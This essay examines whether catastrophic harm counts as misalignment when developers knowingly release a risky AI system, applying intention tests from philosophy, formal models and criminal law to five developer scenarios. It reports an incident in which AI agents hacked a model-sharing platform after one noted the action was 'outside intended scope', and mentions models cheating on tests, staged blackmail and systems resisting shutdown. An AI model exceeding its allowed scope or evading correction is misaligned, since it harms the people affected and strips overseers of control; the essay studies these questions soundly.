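# Defining AI misalignment when developers ignore catastrophic risk: intended or unintended harm?

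## What misalignment means and why the developer's intention matters

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want them to do. A system that pursues something else is misaligned. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, traces the concern to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people should be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire.

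Developers train modern AI models rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. They first train a model on very large datasets until it imitates patterns in human language and reasoning, then use feedback and reward signals to push it toward answers that seem more helpful. The second step can teach the wrong thing. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 introduction for policymakers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, mentions models that cheat on a test because training has led them to put winning ahead of the rules. In *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, Dung (2023) argues that faults of this kind become more harmful and harder to remove as systems grow more capable. The most extreme outcomes he considers are human extinction and a permanent loss of human control over society.

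Most definitions of misalignment compare what a system does with what its developers intended. This works when the developers plainly wanted one thing and got another. It is much less clear whether developers intended a catastrophe if they heard that their system might cause one, did not want it, and released the system anyway. Anyone who estimates the probability that alignment fails has to decide, because the answer determines which catastrophes the estimate includes.

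### Definitions that rest on intention

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed the simplest of these definitions in 2018 under the name "intent alignment". As he explained on the podcast AXRP (2021), an AI system is aligned when it is trying to do what people want of it, and misaligned when it is not. The definition does not depend on how competent the system is. An assistant that buys apples because it believes its employer likes them is still aligned even if the employer prefers oranges, since it acted on its best guess about the employer's wishes. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, clarifies that on Christiano's notion it is not enough for the system to happen to want the same things as the person. It must have something like a hypothesis about what the person wants, and act on it.

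In Dung's minimal sense, a system has a goal when attributing that goal to it helps people predict, understand or control its behaviour. For example, a chess program is easier to follow if one supposes that it wants the opponent's queen. Saying that a program is "trying" to do something therefore need not be a claim about its inner life.

Carlsmith defines "misaligned behavior" as behaviour that the system's designers did not intend and that arises from problems with the system's objectives. In his example, a system built to make money on the stock market misjudges whether a stock will go up or down, and loses money. Nobody intended the loss, but the system's objective was still to make money, so the behaviour is unintended but not misaligned. Misaligned behaviour usually looks competent, and Carlsmith likens it to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation.

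Google DeepMind uses a definition that also requires harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines misalignment as occurring when an AI system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer". Since it is hard to say what an AI system knows, Shah and colleagues later give a more exact version, in which the system's outputs cause harm for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers "would not endorse". A reason is intrinsic if the system could in principle predict it, so it must be present in the system or in its training process. If a system jokes about death with a user who is at a funeral, and it hasn't been told about the funeral, the reason for the harm lies outside the system, so Shah and colleagues call this a mistake rather than misalignment.

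CSIS uses a broader definition, under which a system is misaligned when its behaviour "diverges from what its developers or users intended". Its examples range from blackmail in a staged experiment to a chatbot that advises someone to walk to the car wash. Carlsmith would presumably attribute the car wash advice to poor competence. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives a practical reason for the broader usage: scientists do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's leading systems have, so much current research settles for "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

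A 2026 incident shows how people apply such a definition. AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Großmann reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described this as a "misalignment incident". One agent had written that the exploit was "outside intended scope" but that it should continue anyway, because the task was impossible otherwise and its peers were doing the same. The agent stated the developers' limit in its own text and then went past it, which is enough to classify the incident as misalignment regardless of how much damage it caused.

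These definitions share the idea of a system that pursues something its developers or deployers (those who put it to use) did not intend. From here on, "misalignment" means this unless otherwise noted.

### Definitions that rest on outcomes

Alignment can be defined without reference to the developer's intention. Christiano's *AI alignment topics*, an undated note on research funding, describes alignment as building AI systems which "robustly advance human interests". A system that ruins those interests fails this standard regardless of what its developers intended. A few lines later, however, the note lists "irreversible unintended effects on society's trajectory" among the dangers the funding should address. Carlsmith similarly suggests that if nobody can distinguish faulty objectives from other faults, one could perhaps drop the word "alignment" and talk about catastrophic behaviour, whatever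 its source.

Other writers define misalignment by the system's goals instead of its effects. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses a definition on which an AI agent is misaligned if it has an undesirable goal. An agent that placed slightly too much value on humans drinking green tea would then be misaligned. The paper therefore says a much stronger definition is needed in any argument that misaligned agents will disempower humanity.

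Großmann prefers to define misalignment against a target fixed in advance, much as negligence law judges an act by what people could know when they acted. An outcome-based definition has the advantage that nobody has to find out what the developers were thinking, but Großmann points out that it can make a system misaligned in retrospect. Suppose an AI system in the year 2000 had invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and Transformers did severe harm decades later. Judged by consequences, the system would become misaligned, although it did exactly what everyone wanted at the time. There is also no obvious date at which to stop counting consequences.

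His warning applies to intention-based definitions too. Intentions can't be observed directly. After a disaster, almost any result can plausibly be called "unintended", and a developer with a reputation to protect has a strong incentive to call it that. It is therefore sensible to ask what the developers believed and wanted when they released the system.

Outcome-based definitions have a further drawback, which to my mind would matter even with perfect foresight: they put together catastrophes that need different remedies.

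The developer's intention matters because it separates a system that escapes its developers' control from one that faithfully carries out a malicious order. Better alignment techniques would have helped in the first case but not in the second, where they may have made things worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that a plan to seize power with advanced AI seems to require a system aligned well enough to carry the plan out, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise this risk.

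### Whose intention, which attitude, which outcome

To apply an intention-based definition of misalignment, one has to decide whose intention counts, which attitude counts as intending, and which outcome the intention must cover. Published definitions usually address only whose intention counts.

Carlsmith and Dung define misalignment relative to the intentions of the system's designers, Shah and colleagues use the developer's intentions, and CSIS uses those of developers or users. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is broader, allowing the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) takes its framework from economics, where a principal delegates a task and an agent carries it out. Under this framework, one has to name the principal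 before calling the agent misaligned.

Whether a system counts as misaligned can depend solely on whose intentions are the standard. A system that deceives the public on its developer's orders is aligned with the developer but misaligned with society. If society's intentions are the standard, a catastrophe that society does not want is unintended, whatever the developers thought about it. Whether developers intended a harm whose risk they ignored therefore affects the classification only if their own intentions are the standard.

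Großmann notes that "intention" can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the person would have endorsed. When developers release a system they know to be dangerous, whether they intended the harm depends on which of these is meant. They gave no instruction to cause harm, and their broader goal may have been profit, but they may well have thought the harm possible. Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that the relation between "intended" and "foreseen" is unclear.

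Whether harm counts as misalignment when the developer is indifferent to it can also depend on small differences of wording. Harm "against the intent of the developer" suggests that the developer had an intention that the harm violated, but a developer who does not care either way may have had none. The longer version in Shah and colleagues requires only that the designers "would not endorse" the reasons for the harm, and a person can withhold endorsement without opposing anything. Dung's test is whether the designer is happy that the system has the goals it has, and an indifferent designer is neither happy nor unhappy about them.

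A definition that refers only to "unintended behaviour" also leaves open what the intention must be about. A company that knowingly releases a risky system intends the release and knowingly exposes other people to the risk, but it does not necessarily intend the system to break free or the deaths that follow. Sometimes the developer has no relevant intention. Carlsmith asks whether designers intended a robot to react in a certain way to an asteroid impact, and observes that the question may have no answer because they never considered asteroids.

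### One release, five kinds of developer

One example helps keep these differences clear. A company's testers estimate a 10% chance that its new AI system will escape correction, meaning that people can no longer shut it down or retrain it, and cause a catastrophe. The company releases the system, and the catastrophe happens.

Suppose that the system acts competently on its objectives, so that plain incompetence is not the explanation. Suppose also that the company both builds and deploys it. "The developers" are the people with the authority to release it, who may not share the testers' opinion. Their state of mind can vary:

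1. The developers are careful but mistaken. The testers' warning never reaches them, and their own checks have led them to believe that the system is safe.
2. The developers receive the warning and ignore it. They never look into whether the figure is right.
3. The developers believe the 10% figure and release the system anyway, perhaps for the revenue or because a competitor is close behind.
4. The developers know about the danger and do not mind whether the catastrophe happens.
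5. The developers want the catastrophe and release the system to bring it about.

Versions 1 and 5 are easy to classify. In Version 1, the careful developers wanted a safe product and got a system that worked against them, which is misalignment on every intention-based definition above. In Version 5, the developers wanted the catastrophe, so their system is aligned with them and the harm is misuse, meaning harm that the people directing the system wanted it to cause. Versions 2 to 4 are harder because the developers had a warning but were not aiming for the catastrophe.

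The word "indifferent" covers two attitudes among the three groups. Developers who ignore the warning, or who believe it and go ahead, are indifferent to the risk. They would prefer that the harm not happen, but they do not care enough to check the danger or reduce it. The developers in version 4 are indifferent to the outcome itself, so they have no preference about whether the harm happens.

If an engineer offered a repair that removed the danger without adding expense, delay or loss of performance, developers who are indifferent only to the risk would accept it. Those who are indifferent to whether the catastrophe happens would have no reason to accept or refuse, and those who want it to happen would refuse. Indifference to the risk also comes in degrees. One company might delay a release by a month to remove a 10% risk of catastrophe, while another might delay it by no more than a day.

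The test is hard to apply to an actual company because real repairs take time and money. An outsider who sees only the release cannot tell whether the developers dismissed the warning, accepted the odds or did not mind the result. Internal messages and a record of what the company spent following up the testers' report would be better evidence.

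## Aiming at, foreseeing and ignoring an outcome

Even a complete record of what the developers believed and wanted would not settle whether they intended the catastrophe, because there is no agreed test of intention. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers have proposed several tests, which sometimes give different results for the same state of mind. They worked mostly with cases about hunters, bombers and surgeons in mind, but the tests are fairly easy to apply to the release of an AI system.

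Versions 2, 3 and 4 of the example need a test. In version 2, the developers ignore the testers' warning of a 10% risk. In version 3, they believe the warning but release the system anyway. In version 4, they do not mind whether the catastrophe happens.

### Side effects that a person foresees

Bentham (1789), in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, distinguished two ways of intending a consequence. A person directly intends a consequence if the prospect of producing it helps motivate them to act. They obliquely intend it if they foresee that it is likely, but the prospect of producing it does not motivate them.

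His example is the death of King William II, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel fatally wounded during a stag hunt. If Tyrrel shot the king out of hatred, he directly intended the death. If he shot at a stag without wishing to hit the king, but saw that he was as likely to kill one as the other, he obliquely intended the king's death. If the thought of the king's death never occurred to him, or he believed there was no danger of it, the killing was unintentional.

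None of the developers in versions 2 to 4 directly intends the catastrophe, since the prospect of it did not motivate them to release the system. Oblique intention is harder to apply because the consequence must have appeared likely. Most people would not call a 10% chance "likely", so the catastrophe in versions 3 and 4 probably falls short, although it would qualify if the testers had estimated 60%. The two versions get the same answer because oblique intention depends on what a person foresaw, not how they felt about it. In version 2, the answer depends on what the developers concluded from the warning. If they read it and concluded that there was no danger, they are like the Tyrrel who saw no danger to the king.

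Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, counted as intended every consequence that a person foresees as certain or probable. He argued that people cannot escape responsibility for a bad consequence they foresaw by pleading that they did not desire it. He recommended this usage for exact moral and legal discussion, but conceded that people who speak of the intention of an act usually mean its desired consequences. He chose a meaning convenient for that purpose, so someone who needs the word for a different purpose, such as sorting AI failures by what would have prevented them, can reasonably choose another.

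If only probable consequences count as intended, the answer also depends on which decision is being judged. Suppose the company plans seven releases, each with an independent 10% chance of catastrophe. The chance that at least one ends in catastrophe is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. On Sidgwick's usage, the developers would intend catastrophe when they approved the whole plan but not when they approved each release, because catastrophe is a probable consequence only of the plan.

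Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, thinks both sides of this dispute are partly right, because what a person intends differs from what they bring about intentionally. He discusses Barrett, who tried to free his Fenian friends from jail by exploding a bomb against the prison wall, and killed twelve people who lived nearby. Even if Barrett was certain people would die, he did not plant the bomb in order to kill them, so he did not intend their deaths. But he did not kill them by accident or mistake either, and Duff would say he killed them intentionally.

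In Duff's account, people intentionally bring about whatever they aim at and any expected side effect that gives a reason against acting. Someone who crosses a snowy lawn does not intentionally mark the snow unless there was a reason to leave it unmarked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a similar case, in which a man paid to pump water into a house's cistern keeps pumping after he realises the water is poisoned. He poisons the inhabitants intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires to harm them.

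This makes the word "unintended" ambiguous in definitions of misalignment. It can mean that the developers did not intend the harm, or that they brought it about unintentionally. The deaths Barrett caused were unintended in the first sense but not in the second. The wording of Carlsmith's definition suggests the first sense, although he leaves the matter open.

Duff's category of expected side effects does not clearly cover a 10% risk, since the developers do not expect the catastrophe to happen. But they know that the release will expose other people to danger, and they expose them intentionally. This is true in both versions 3 and 4. The developers in version 4 may not see the reason against endangering people, but Duff would still hold them answerable for doing it.

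### Planning for the outcome

The philosopher Michael Bratman described intention in terms of its role in planning. On his account, a person who intends an outcome works out how to achieve it, tracks whether the attempt is succeeding (and tries again if it isn't), and rules out conflicting plans. *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) builds a formal logic around these three features.

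Bratman illustrates the difference between intending and foreseeing with two bombers, in a passage reprinted in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*. Terror Bomber attacks a school to kill the children and terrorise the enemy's population. Strategic Bomber attacks a munitions plant, knowing that he will also destroy the school next to it. He has worried a lot about the children but decided that the benefit of destroying the plant outweighs their deaths. Both men know that the children will die, but only Terror Bomber has made their deaths part of his plan. If someone evacuated the school the night before, Terror Bomber would need a new plan, whereas Strategic Bomber would carry on and presumably be relieved.

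In versions 2 to 4, nobody at the company works out how to make the system escape, and nobody rejects a safety measure because it would prevent the escape. The free repair described earlier tests for the last of Bratman's marks, since only developers who want the catastrophe would have a reason to refuse it.

The second mark needs more care, because the developers in version 3 may watch closely for signs of escape so that they can stop it. Monitoring an outcome is therefore weak evidence of intending it. It would be stronger evidence if the developers found that the system had not escaped and tried to help it escape.

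A simpler test is whether the developers would act the same way if the harm were impossible. In all three versions they would. They release the system for revenue, or because a competitor is close behind, and those reasons would remain. Duff's closely related test is whether the action would have failed if the effect had not occurred. Barrett's action would not have failed if everyone living near the prison had survived.

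Duff also considers a man who wants to get out of London and boards the first available plane, knowing that it is going to Manchester. He does not intend to go to Manchester, because his action would not fail if the plane landed at Luton instead. The developers in version 4 closely resemble this man, because they would consider their release a success with or without the catastrophe.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) illustrates a flaw in the counterfactual test with the example of Louis, who plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are going to have lunch. Louis wants both of them dead and would plant the bomb to kill either one alone, so the test gives the absurd result that he intends neither death. The test would also clear a developer who wanted both the revenue and the catastrophe of intending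 the catastrophe, as long as the revenue was reason enough to release the system.

### Outcomes too close to the aim

Every test that depends on a person's aim requires a way to separate that aim from the side effects of pursuing it. Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem in connection with the doctrine of double effect, a moral principle usually credited to Thomas Aquinas. The doctrine holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing something good, even though causing the same harm as a means to that good would be wrong.

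Some harms are so close to the means that calling them side effects seems like a trick. Someone who shoves a soldier onto a live grenade to shield other people could claim to have intended only that his body absorb the blast, not that he be hurt. Shelly Kagan, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, says we would certainly call the harm intended. Philosophers have made many proposals for how close a harm must be to the means to count as intended, but according to the encyclopedia no clear resolution has emerged.

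In the release example, the catastrophe is usually far from the aim, because the company's revenue does not depend on the system escaping. Closeness becomes a problem if the developers want the dangerous property itself. Suppose customers pay extra for a system that nobody can interrupt, and the company builds one. The developers then intend that nobody can shut it down. They might say they wanted only reliability, not a loss of control, but these may be two descriptions of the same fact. The deaths that follow are a further consequence, so one could reasonably conclude that the developers intended the system to resist shutdown but did not intend the deaths.

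Warren Quinn answered the closeness problem by asking whether the person deliberately involved the victims in something in order to benefit from their involvement. If so, it does not matter whether the person intended the harm itself. A company that released an untested system to learn from its effects on the public would be using the public in this way. If the company released the system for revenue instead, it would not be using people who had never been its customers, even if they died in the resulting catastrophe.

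*What have I done?*, a philosophical paper on double effect, rejects closeness and foresight as criteria, even when foresight is combined with some degree of probability. It relies instead on people's ordinary shared understanding of what counts as doing a given action. That works well for shootings and bombings, which people have long described, but there may be little shared understanding of what counts as "releasing an AI system that might escape".

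Developers cannot justify a harm just by showing that it was an unintended side effect. Defenders of double effect also require the good to be large enough to compensate for the harm, and plausible versions of the doctrine require people to minimise the harm and look for less harmful alternatives. Michael Walzer argues that people must be willing to take on extra risk themselves or give up some of the benefit. The developers in version 2 never looked for an alternative, and those in version 4 have no motive to look.

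### The release decision in numbers

Formal definitions of intention make these ideas precise enough to calculate with. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) base their definition on the idea that a person intends an outcome if another action would be just as good for them if it were guaranteed to bring about that outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the insurance money anyway, but he would still want to if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car.

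Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition has two steps. Suppose an agent chooses action *a*, and hold some set of outcomes fixed at the values they would have if the agent did *a*.

1. The agent intends to affect an outcome if it belongs to a set that, once fixed, makes some alternative action at least as good as *a*. The set must be minimal, meaning that fixing only part of it would not be enough.
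2. The agent intends to bring about a particular result if they intend to affect that outcome, they consider the result possible, and no other possible result has a higher expected value for them.

Using sets of outcomes solves the problem of Louis. He would still plant the bomb if only one of Rufus and Sibella were certain to die anyway, but not if both were. Both deaths belong to the minimal set, so he intends both.

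Ward and colleagues keep this structure but fix outcomes only in particular circumstances. This corrects an oddity in the earlier definition, under which an agent can intend something it cannot influence. For example, a video app's algorithm might benefit most when users fall asleep with the app running. Under the earlier definition, the algorithm intends this even if it cannot make anyone fall asleep. Ward and colleagues prove that, under their definition, an agent never intends an outcome that would be the same whatever it did.

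Both definitions were written for AI agents, but they apply to anyone who maximises expected value, and as a simplification we can treat a company that way. The payoffs here are invented. Suppose that releasing the system brings the developers revenue worth 10, and that holding it back brings nothing. The catastrophe is worth −50 to the developers in versions 2 and 3, and 0 to those in version 4. For comparison, the developers in version 5 want the catastrophe and value it at +200. The developers in version 2 have dismissed the warning, so they put the probability of catastrophe at zero, while the others accept the figure of 10%.

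The table below gives the expected value of releasing the system, then the value of holding it back when one or both outcomes are fixed. "Catastrophe fixed" means that the catastrophe happens in the same cases whether or not the company releases the system. If neither outcome is fixed, holding back is worth 0 in every version.

| Version | Value of catastrophe | Believed probability | Release | Hold back, revenue fixed | Hold back, catastrophe fixed | Hold back, both fixed | Catastrophe intended? |
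|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −50 | 0% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | No |
| 3 | −50 | 10% | 5 | 10 | −5 | 5 | No |
| 4 | 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | No |
| 5 | +200 | 10% | 30 | 10 | 20 | 30 | Yes |

In version 3, releasing the system is worth 10 − (0.1 × 50) = 5. If the company would get the revenue anyway, holding back would be worth 10, so the developers would hold back. The revenue therefore explains the release on its own. If the catastrophe would happen in the same 10% of cases anyway, holding back would be worth −5, so the developers would still release. Fixing both outcomes makes holding back exactly as good as releasing, but the set containing both isn't minimal, because fixing the revenue was enough. The developers therefore intend the revenue and not the catastrophe.

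In version 5, releasing is worth 10 + (0.1 × 200) = 30. Fixing the revenue raises the value of holding back to only 10, and fixing the catastrophe raises it to only 20. Fixing both raises it to 30, so the developers intend to affect both. Since they prefer the catastrophe to its absence, they intend it to happen.

The result does not depend on the particular numbers. Suppose the developers value the revenue at *v* and the catastrophe at *k*, and put the probability of catastrophe at *p*, where *v* and *p* are above zero. Releasing is worth *v* + *pk*. Holding back with the revenue fixed is worth *v*, which is at least as good whenever *k* is zero or negative. In this model, then, developers who choose to release intend the catastrophe only if they would gain from it, whatever its probability. The developers in version 4 would release the system even at a 99% risk without intending the catastrophe,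 while those in version 5 would intend it even at a risk of one in a million.

The same model also measures how indifferent the developers are to the risk. They will release the system as long as *p* is below *v* divided by the size of the loss. In version 3 this limit is 10/50, or 20%. For developers who put the loss at 1,000 it would be 1%, and those in version 4 would release the system however high *p* was. Two companies with the same intentions can therefore accept very different levels of danger.

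The calculation changes if, when the developers in version 3 hold back, a rival takes the revenue and releases a system with a 20% chance of catastrophe. Holding back is then worth −10. Fixing the revenue raises this to 0, fixing the catastrophe at 10% raises it to −5, and only fixing both raises it to 5, the value of releasing. The developers therefore do intend to affect whether the catastrophe happens, but they intend for it not to happen. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat a failed operation the same way. If a surgeon removes part of a cancer patient's lung because nothing else could save him, and the patient dies, the surgeon intended to affect whether he lived but did not intend his death.

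What the developers intend also depends on which alternative we compare their choice with. Suppose the company could delay the release and repair the system. It would still earn 10, but it would lose a lead over its competitors that it values at 6. Delaying is worth 4, so the developers in version 3 release the system immediately for an expected 5. They would earn the revenue either way, so compared with delaying, they intend to keep their lead. The catastrophe is still unintended. *Contrastive Intentions* argues that intentions always involve an alternative, so it can be wrong to say that someone intends to do one thing, but acceptable to say that they intend to do it rather than another. On this view, it may be acceptable to say that the developers intend to endanger people rather than delay the release, even if it is wrong to say simply that they intend to endanger people.

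Formal definitions do not solve the problem of closeness, because someone has to decide which outcomes to list separately. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a version of the trolley problem in which a person diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting a man stops it before it can kill five others. The person intended to kill the man if the model lists hitting him and killing him as one outcome, but intended only to hit him if it lists them separately. Likewise, for the company that sells an uninterruptible system, the catastrophe counts as intended if the model lists it and the loss of control that customers are paying for as one outcome.

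Another limitation is that both definitions require a probability and a value for every outcome. The table has the developers in version 2 assign the harm a probability of zero, but people who ignore a warning may never form a view on how likely it is.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blameworthiness separately from intention. They start with how much the action raised the probability of harm compared with an alternative. In the simple example without a competitor, releasing the system raises the probability of catastrophe from 0 to 0.1, so the degree of blameworthiness is 0.1. If the alternative would have cost the agent more, they multiply this by (*N* − extra cost)/*N*, where a larger *N* gives less weight to the cost. If holding the system back costs the company 10 more than releasing it and *N* is 40, the degree of blameworthiness falls to 0.1 × 30/40 = 0.075.

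This figure is the same whether developers dread the catastrophe or want it, and it can also be the same if they ignored the warning. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a lazy doctor who gives a patient a drug without reading the warnings about its side effects. They would judge him by the probability he should have assigned to those side effects, not the one he did. In their view, a full judgement of moral responsibility requires causation, blameworthiness and intention.

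### How criminal law grades these states of mind

Criminal lawyers have to distinguish between culpable states of mind because convictions and sentences depend on them. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state laws, uses four levels:

- **Purpose:** it is the person's conscious object to cause the result.
- **Knowledge:** the person is aware that the result is practically certain.
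- **Recklessness:** the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk.
- **Negligence:** the person should be aware of such a risk but is not.

The developers in versions 3 and 4 did not aim at the catastrophe, and a 10% chance is far from practical certainty. They seem reckless, since a 10% risk of mass death is substantial and it is hard to see how revenue could justify it. In version 2, the developers are reckless if they were aware of the risk and disregarded it, and negligent if they sincerely believed there was none.

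Under the Code, someone also counts as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it does not. Lawyers call this wilful blindness, and courts often also ask whether the person took deliberate steps to avoid learning the truth. A developer who suspects that the testers are right, and cancels a follow-up study for that reason, comes close to wilful blindness. But 10% is not a high probability, and the rule concerns existing facts, such as whether the system already resists shutdown, rather than future events such as a catastrophe.

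The Code treats a reckless killing as murder if the circumstances show extreme indifference to the value of human life. That description fits version 4 well and could fit version 3. A reckless killer can therefore be guilty of the same crime as someone who killed on purpose, even though their aims differed.

In the English case *Woollin* (1998), a man had thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The House of Lords held that, if the man's purpose was not to cause death or serious injury, a jury may find that he intended such harm only if it was virtually certain and he realised this. With a risk of 10%, a jury could not use this rule to find that the developers intended to kill anyone.

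German law requires a much lower probability but also considers the person's attitude. Under the doctrine of *dolus eventualis*, or conditional intent, a person intends a result if they recognise it as possible and not entirely remote, and either approve of it or come to terms with it for the sake of what they want. If they seriously trust, rather than vaguely hope, that it will not happen, they are only negligent.

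A court can find that someone intended a result they did not want. In 1955, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on the case of two robbers who had choked a man to death with a leather strap. They would have preferred him to live, and had first tried to knock him out with a sandbag because they feared the strap might kill him. When the sandbag failed, they used the strap anyway, and the court found that they had intended his death.

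The developers in version 4 easily fit *dolus eventualis*, since they recognise the danger and are content with either result. In version 3, the answer depends on what the developers told themselves. They intended the catastrophe if they accepted that pursuing revenue might cause it, but not if they seriously trusted that it would not happen, which is hard to do while believing the risk is 10%. In version 2, developers who thought the warning was nonsense did not recognise the danger. Those who suspected it was true and came to terms with that could count as intending the result.

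How broadly a legal system defines intention depends partly on what other categories it has. American and English lawyers can call someone reckless, so they don't need to stretch intention to cover people who accept a serious risk. German law has no general category of recklessness between intent and negligence, and the form of intent it calls *dolus eventualis* covers much of what American lawyers would call recklessness. A definition of misalignment that sorts harm only into intended and unintended likewise has no middle category for the indifferent developer.

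AI researchers need not adopt the German answer, because legal categories are meant to grade blame and punishment, while a technical definition may be meant to show which failures better alignment techniques could have prevented. Someone can think the developers in version 4 deserve a murder conviction and still say that their system did something they did not intend.

### Where the tests divide

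The tests classify the catastrophe differently largely because they differ on whether foreseeing a harm is enough to intend it, and on how probable the harm must be. If intending a harm requires aiming at it, the catastrophe is unintended in versions 2 to 4 at any probability. If foresight is enough, the answer depends on the test's probability threshold. A 10% chance of catastrophe meets only the German threshold, and the German test also requires that the developers accept the outcome.

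If the testers had put the risk at 99%, and the developers in versions 3 and 4 had believed them and released the system anyway, the catastrophe would count as obliquely intended. It would also count as intended on Sidgwick's usage, and as knowingly caused under the Model Penal Code. An English jury could probably find that the developers intended it. It would still be unintended on every test that requires the developers to have aimed at it.

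The table applies the tests to the original figure of 10%.

| Test | Is foresight enough? | How probable must the harm be? | Version 2: ignore the warning | Version 3: accept the odds | Version 4: do not mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct intention | No | Any probability | Unintended | Unintended | Unintended |
| Bratman's three marks | No | Any probability | Unintended | Unintended | Unintended |
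| Counterfactual and failure tests | No | Any probability | Unintended | Unintended | Unintended |
| Formal definitions | No | Any probability above zero | Unintended | Unintended | Unintended |
| Oblique intention | Yes | Likely | Unintended | Probably unintended | Probably unintended |
| Sidgwick's usage | Yes | Certain or probable | Unintended | Unintended | Unintended |
| Model Penal Code: purpose | No | Any probability | Not met; negligent or reckless | Not met; reckless | Not met; reckless, perhaps with extreme indifference |
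| Model Penal Code: knowledge | Yes | Practically certain | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| English law (*Woollin*) | A jury may infer intention from it | Virtually certain | Unintended | Unintended | Unintended |
| *Dolus eventualis* | Only with acceptance | Possible and not entirely remote | Intended only if they suspected the danger and accepted it | Intended unless they seriously trusted it would not happen | Intended |

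## The argument that indifferent developers cause unintended harm

Several AI safety researchers have considered developers like those in versions 2 to 4 and called the resulting catastrophe unintended. Their arguments rely on what the developers expected, what they would have preferred, and how the system fails, rather than on Bratman's marks or the formal definitions. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, ran the survey behind one of these arguments and made two of the others himself, so the arguments are less independent than they look.

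### What the developers expected

For *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021), Bensinger asked people working on long-term AI risk how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them "wanted/intended". One anonymous respondent saw a large chance that the deployers would not care, but still counted the catastrophe as unintended because "the back of their brains will still have expected something other than instant death". If the respondent had not counted such cases as unintended, their answer would have been about 0.85 instead of 0.96.

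The argument has two premises:

1. Deployers who say they do not care still expect, without thinking about it, that the system will not kill everyone.
2. If a system does something its deployers did not expect, it does something they did not intend.

It follows that the catastrophe is unintended, however little the deployers cared.

The first premise is a reasonable guess about developers' psychology. Developers who dismiss their testers' warning presumably keep hiring staff and signing contracts for next year, which suggests they expect to survive. Those who believe the 10% figure also expect to survive, since they think they have a 90% chance.

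The second premise is false. A student who expects to fail an exam may still be trying to pass it, and a pass would then be unexpected but intended. It is true that nobody can intend a result they believe to be impossible, but this weaker premise applies only to developers who were certain that there was no danger.

Developers' expectations also depend on how likely a catastrophe is. If testers put the risk at 99% and the developers believed them, the developers would expect the catastrophe. The argument would then no longer show that the catastrophe was unintended, even though their aim in releasing the system would be the same.

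It is also unclear what kind of attitude it is to have an expectation in the back of one's mind. Such an expectation doesn't meet Bratman's criteria for an intention, since the developers who ignored the warning neither took steps to keep people alive nor watched for trouble. They assumed that everyone would survive, much as a driver assumes that the next bridge is still standing.

The respondent may instead have been predicting what the deployers would say if asked whether this was what they had in mind. That is weak evidence, because almost anyone would say no after a disaster. The most defensible reading is that the expectation reveals a preference, since people who dismiss a warning may still be horrified by the result.

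Other respondents seem to have classified careless deployers in the same way. One thought that researchers might solve the technical problems but the people building advanced AI might not follow their advice. Another thought those people might implement a solution "poorly or not at all". Both gave this as a reason for putting a higher probability on AI systems not doing what their deployers wanted than on a bad future caused by too little technical safety research. So they must have counted at least some of the resulting catastrophes as unintended. Neither said whether the deployers would know about the danger.

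### Preferences the developers never stated

Bensinger explicitly appealed to preferences in the comments on Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), a forum post about whether an AI system can safely learn to be helpful while keeping its user in control. Wei Dai and Christiano had been debating how much the word "alignment" should cover, and Bensinger defined the problem as using advanced AI to do something ambitious without inadvertently causing anything terrible "relative to the operator's explicit and implicit preferences".

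People have explicit preferences, which they state, and implicit preferences, which they do not, such as a diner's preference for soup without broken glass in it. A system that serves soup with glass in it has gone against what the diner wanted, even though the order did not mention glass.

On this definition, a system can still be misaligned when the harm it causes results from its developers' carelessness. Bensinger wrote that if developers get alignment right but make a moral error by their own standards, the error should not automatically cause a catastrophe, and that the system should fail gracefully even if they do not foresee every way it could go wrong. Not counting such failures as misalignment would mean ignoring how prone the system is to catastrophic accidents "just because the developer was being dumb".

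With the payoffs used earlier, the developers in version 3 prefer releasing the system to holding it back. They end up with 10 if no catastrophe happens, but if one does, the revenue of 10 and the loss of 50 leave them at −40. A catastrophe therefore goes badly against their preferences, even though the decision to release fits them. Accepting the risk of a loss does not mean they prefer the loss, though it may affect how much sympathy they deserve.

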